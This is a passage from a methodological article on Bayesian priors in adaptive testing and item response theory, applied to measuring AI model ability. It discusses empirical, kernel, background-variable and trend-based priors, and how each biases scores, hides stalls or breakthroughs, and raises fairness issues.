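The third step finds the μ and τ that maximise the marginal likelihood. For each trial pair, the program averages each examinee's likelihood over the corresponding normal distribution of ability, then multiplies the averages together. Chalmers and Campbell describe this procedure for patients who answer the same items before and after treatment. The first occasion sets the zero and unit of the scale, and the mean and variance of the second are free to differ. This works only if the items have not become easier or harder between occasions. If AI developers have trained on similar questions in the meantime, the estimate of μ will include part of the resulting drop in item difficulty.

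If the recent examinees' published scores are EAP scores, the old prior distorts their mean and spread, and a new prior based on them inherits the distortion. Suppose recent abilities have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and each test supplies 7.5 units of information (I). EAP scores under a standard normal prior then average only 2.65. ML scores average 3, but measurement error raises their standard deviation to 1.06. In the normal approximation, the marginal likelihood corrects for this by subtracting the error variance, 1/I, from the variance of the ML scores.

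The next table shows the example of 30 items with b = 2 under prior means of 0 and 3. The prior standard deviation is 1 in both columns, and each examinee gets the expected score.

| True ability | Estimate, prior mean 0 | Estimate, prior mean 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 3.23 | 3.77 |
| 6 | 3.78 | 4.58 |

The new prior removes 70% of the bias at θ = 4, but it makes scores too high for examinees below 3. An examinee at 2 now scores 0.12 too high instead of 0.24 too low, and one at 0, who belongs to the old population, scores 0.61 too high. Moving the mean also barely improves comparisons between examinees who share the prior, because it raises all their scores. The true gap of 2 between abilities 2 and 4 appears as 1.47 under the old prior and 1.66 under the new one. If the tests were equally informative, the normal approximation would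 give no improvement.

The estimated spread can matter more than the mean. Suppose recent examinees have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With 7.5 units of information, a prior fitted to them shrinks a newcomer's distance from 3 by 35%, whereas the original standard normal prior shrinks the distance from 0 by 12%. At θ = 4 the recent prior gives the smaller bias, −0.35 against −0.47, but at θ = 5 it gives the larger, −0.70 against −0.59. An up-to-date prior fitted to closely matched examinees can therefore understate a breakthrough more than an outdated prior does. Widening the recent prior, as in the last section, reduces this risk.

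### A prior without an assumed shape

The distribution of recent abilities need not be normal. The Python package *adaptivetesting*, which Engicht and colleagues published in 2026, can build a prior from a sample by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every value in the sample and averages the curves. The package also offers normal and skew-normal priors, and it accepts any other density that a computer can differentiate and integrate.

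A kernel prior can show two clusters of examinees or a long tail, which a normal curve would smooth away. But the method uses the sample values without correction, so the prior includes the shrinkage in EAP scores or the errors in ML scores.

Above the best examinee in the sample, the density also falls off quickly. One common rule sets the standard deviation of each small curve at the sample's standard deviation times n^(−1/5), where n is the sample size. For 100 ML scores like those described above, that gives 0.42. One unit above the highest score, the kernel prior then pulls an estimate down with a force of at least 5.6, compared with 4 for the standard normal prior at θ = 4. A kernel prior therefore suits only newcomers who fall within the range of recent examinees.

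The walkthrough by Engicht and colleagues incidentally shows how a prior that is too narrow affects ability estimates. They simulated 100 children from a population with a standard deviation of 2 and scored them by MAP with a prior standard deviation of 1. The plotted estimates tended to be too high for weak children and too low for strong ones, and the root mean squared error was 0.575. In the normal approximation, the same stopping rule would give an error of 0.49 with this prior and 0.40 with a prior standard deviation of 2.

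### What background facts can add

In 1999 the psychometrician Wim van der Linden showed how to start an adaptive test using background information about the examinee. A regression fitted to earlier examinees predicts ability from variables such as response time on a previous test, and the prediction replaces the usual starting value of zero. *An explanatory item response theory method for alleviating the cold-start problem* addresses the same problem in online learning systems, which start with no information about a new student's ability.

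Matteucci and Veldkamp, in *On the Use of MCMC CAT with Empirical Prior Information*, also used the regression in scoring. They centre each examinee's prior on the regression's prediction, as in the conditioning step of large surveys, and draw ability values from the posterior by simulation. The method made estimates more accurate with both simulated and real data, including intelligence tests for personnel selection, above all in short tests and at extreme abilities. They warn that an unreliable prior can start the test far from the examinee's true ability, though they add that starting everyone at zero has the same effect on very strong and very weak examinees.

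Bhaktha and Lechner likewise note that background information in the prior can reduce shrinkage toward the population mean. How much it does so depends on how well the background variables predict ability. Let R² be the share of the variance in ability that they explain in a standard normal population. Examinees at θ have an average predicted ability of only R²θ, because even their backgrounds are less exceptional than they are. The prior variance is the unexplained remainder, 1 − R². Putting both into the bias formula gives

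bias ≈ −θ / (I + 1/(1 − R²))

With 7.5 units of information, the bias at θ = 4 is −0.47 without background variables, −0.42 when they explain half the variance in ability, and −0.23 when they explain 90%. Background variables move the prior mean toward the strong examinee's ability but also narrow the prior, which cancels much of the benefit.

Under a precision rule, which stops the test when the posterior standard deviation reaches s, the average bias in this approximation is −θs², whatever the value of R². Better background variables shorten the test but do not reduce this bias.

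Simulations in *Empirical Priors in Polytomous Computerized Adaptive Tests* (Frans, Braeken and colleagues, 2023) fit this result. One study imitated a clinical interview in which the clinician first rates each patient from 0 to 4. The rating explained more than half the variance in the trait. Among 5,000 simulated patients, a prior based on the rating shortened the test for 68% and lengthened it for 3%, with a median saving of one item, or 20%. The absolute error fell for 51% of the patients and rose for 49%.

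### When the background facts mislead

In another simulation, Frans and colleagues deliberately misplaced the prior. They created 200 item banks, each with 30 or 60 highly informative items, modelled on a large family of health questionnaires, and simulated 900 patients for each bank. Each patient's prior had its mean at the true value or one or two units away from it, with a variance of 1, 0.5 or 0.25. The table gives the average absolute bias when every test had at least four items.

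| Error in the prior mean | Prior variance 1 | Prior variance 0.5 | Prior variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The weighted-average formula gives nearly the same figures if the items supply about 16 units of information, so the damage could be predicted if the error in the prior were known, but in practice nobody knows it. In the simulation, a test with a precision rule usually stopped too early to recover from a bad start, although some researchers had expected it to recover by running longer.

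Overestimating a strong examinee could instead exhaust the item bank. When a patient at 3 had a prior centred at 5, the program looked for items at a level where the bank had few. With the smaller banks, 2.3% of tests used every item without reaching the required precision, mostly for patients at 3 whose prior was much too high. A tester who overestimates a new AI model could run out of items in the same way.

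Frans and colleagues reduced the bias by widening the prior or requiring more items, but either change eliminated the reduction in test length. *Empirical Priors on Theta to Improve Precision in Computerized Adaptive Tests*, which limited how often each item could appear, found better efficiency and accuracy when the bank was large and the prior correlated highly with true ability. Neither condition holds reliably for new AI models above the range of existing items.

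A tester can also adjust the prior using the examinee's answers instead of background facts. Raîche, Blais and Magis (2007), in *Adaptive estimators of trait level in adaptive testing*, proposed versions of MAP and EAP that adjust the prior after each item according to the previous estimate. The simplest version resets only the prior mean. If the program chooses items whose difficulty matches the current estimate and the examinee answers the first five correctly, ordinary MAP with a standard normal prior gives an estimate of 1.54, while the version with a moving mean gives 3.16.

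The moving prior mean pulls the estimate toward its previous value rather than toward the calibration population. As successive estimates stabilize, this pull disappears and the result approaches the ML estimate. The method therefore mainly limits early jumps and adds no outside evidence. It also counts earlier answers twice, once in the likelihood and once through the prior mean, so the posterior standard deviation overstates the precision of the score.

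### Release dates, training compute and related tests

For AI models, the obvious background facts are release date, compute used in development and model family. An analysis can use a trend in any of these in two ways, which have very different effects on a new model's score.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* keeps the trend out of the score. The method first estimates each language model's ability from its answers and only then fits a straight line to the abilities:

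θ ≈ a log(compute) + b

The researchers fit a and b separately for each mixture of training data, using AI models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, so each line describes a family of similarly trained models. A model that does worse than expected for its compute falls below the line, and its low score is left unchanged. METR also fits time horizons first, then regresses them on release dates to estimate how fast they double.

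A trend fitted to the scores afterwards still reflects any shrinkage in them. On the 30 items with b = 2, abilities of 2, 3, 4 and 5 give MAP estimates of 1.76, 2.60, 3.23 and 3.60 under a standard normal prior, so a linear rise in ability would look like a slowdown. WLE scores and harder items would largely prevent this.

The joint Bayesian refit of METR's data mentioned earlier estimates the parameters of a trend curve along with the AI models' abilities. It treats each model's ability as the curve's value at the model's release date plus a random deviation, so the curve is the mean of a hierarchical prior. A new model's answers help shape the curve, which pulls the model's estimated ability toward the value expected at its release date.

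The strength of the prior's pull toward the curve depends on how closely AI models usually follow it. If their deviations have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a test supplies 7.5 units of information, the prior shrinks a new model's estimated departure from the trend by 60%. With 100 units, it shrinks it by 10%. The refit used four curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. They fitted the existing data about equally well but gave very different predictions for future models. An ability estimate from a short test of the next AI model would therefore depend on the choice of curve, which past results cannot settle.

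Scores on a related test may be a better guide than release dates. *Item Response Scaling Laws* reports a correlation of 0.99 across language models between ability estimates from the easier and harder parts of the ARC science benchmark. For the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, the correlation was 0.80, based on only 12 models. If these correlations held for true ability, a prior based on the first test would have a weight of 87% for ARC and 27% for AIME against 7.5 units of new information, so the second ARC score would mostly repeat the first. The correlations come from models well below the current frontier, and a strong new model might not follow them.

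### Equal answers and unequal scores

Frans and colleagues report van der Linden's view that educational testing has avoided prior information only out of concern that using earlier results may be unfair to students. In the 30-item example, the same answers give an estimate of 3.23 under the calibration population's prior and 3.77 under the prior for recent examinees. If a tester used the second prior only for AI models with large training budgets, a small developer's system could give the same answers as one of those models and score about half a unit lower. Developers would also gain by overstating their compute.

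Frans and colleagues think background information is more acceptable in clinical work, where the goal is diagnosis and practitioners already combine a patient's history with reports from several people. A patient doesn't benefit from being treated like everyone else who gave the same answers if their history suggests a different conclusion. A leaderboard is more like the contest Mislevy had in mind when he rejected separate priors for girls and boys.

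Van der Linden's original use of background facts largely avoids the objection. If these facts affect only the choice of the first items and the final score is a WLE, two examinees who give the same answers to the same items get the same score. An examinee with a poor starting point may get a less precise score, but requiring a minimum precision, calculated without the prior, can limit that disadvantage.

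### Building progress into the measure of progress

Suppose each generation of AI models has been 0.8 units stronger than the last, and a tester centres the prior for the next one on that trend, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test supplies 7.5 units of information, so the prior has a weight of 35%. If progress stops, the reported gain is still 0.28 on average. If the true gain doubles to 1.6, the average reported gain is only 1.32. The prior therefore makes stalls and breakthroughs, the most important events to detect, look more like ordinary progress.

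Past progress is evidence about ability. If the trend continues, an estimate that uses a trend prior will on average be closer to the truth than a lucky score taken at face value. But whether the trend continues is the question under study. Comparing the forecast with the score afterwards also understates the forecast's error, because the forecast is already part of the score. If the trend predicts a gain of 0.8 and none occurs, the forecast appears to be off by only 0.52.

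Estimating the prior from the previous generation's answers, instead of projecting a trend forward, makes the assumption less obvious but does not remove it. If that generation's mean is known exactly and w is again the weight on the answers, the earlier formula for patients' change becomes

reported gain = w × latest gain + (1 − w) × previous gain

When a prior is one generation out of date at every release and progress is steady, each score is too low by the same amount, so the gains between releases are correct. If the pace changes, part of the change appears in the scores one generation late. A fixed prior understates every gain, but it never produces a gain that did not happen.

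### Too few AI models at the frontier

An empirical-Bayes prior for a large school year can draw on thousands of pupils, but a tester may find only five AI models comparable to a new one. If true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and each test provides 7.5 units of information, the standard error of the five models' estimated mean ability is 0.48. The prior has a weight of only 12% in the new model's score, so an error of that size moves the score by 0.06.

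Error in the estimated spread is a greater danger. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, maximizing the marginal likelihood gives an estimate of zero in about 22% of samples of five examinees, because measurement error alone is enough to explain the differences between their scores. The resulting prior has no spread, so a new examinee's ability estimate equals the group's mean whatever the answers are. With 20 examinees, this happens in about 0.5% of samples. A tester can prevent it by setting a minimum spread, or can use a fully Bayesian hierarchical analysis, which averages over the plausible values of the mean and spread. However, five versions of one developer's system may provide little more information than one version.

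Unlike people, AI models can usefully answer the same question many times. In simulations for *Item Response Scaling Laws*, a simple response model recovered item difficulties from only two test takers when it used success probabilities with a random error of 0.01. With single right-or-wrong answers, recovery took at least 64 test takers. Reducing the error in a success probability to 0.01 by repeated sampling takes about 2,500 attempts at a question with a 50% success rate. Repeated sampling can help with calibration but does little for the prior. Even if the tester knew the abilities of five AI models exactly, the standard error of their population's mean would fall only from 0.48 to 0.45.

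### Forecasting ability and certifying a score

A laboratory choosing items for its next AI model needs a forecast of the model's ability before it has any answers to score. It should base the forecast on release dates, compute, related tests and results from the same model family, and judge it by its average error. Two models with the same answers may get different predictions, but this does not matter for a forecast. *Item Response Scaling Laws* reports a test of this kind, in which researchers used small language models to predict which training mixtures would do best at a larger size. The method matched or beat older ones on seven of ten benchmarks but found no useful trend on the other three, where most questions had similar difficulty.

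A certified score, in contrast, is a claim about what the examinee showed on the test. It should give equal credit for equal answers and should not rise because the tester expected improvement. WLE meets both requirements when the items are suitable.

Chalmers and Campbell suggest computing two estimates of change when a person seems to differ from their group, the Bayesian one and one without an informative prior. A new AI model that may have broken the trend is such a case. If the tester publishes the WLE, its standard error and the prior used for any forecast, readers can see how much of the forecast came from the model's answers, and can replace the prior when the next release makes it obsolete.
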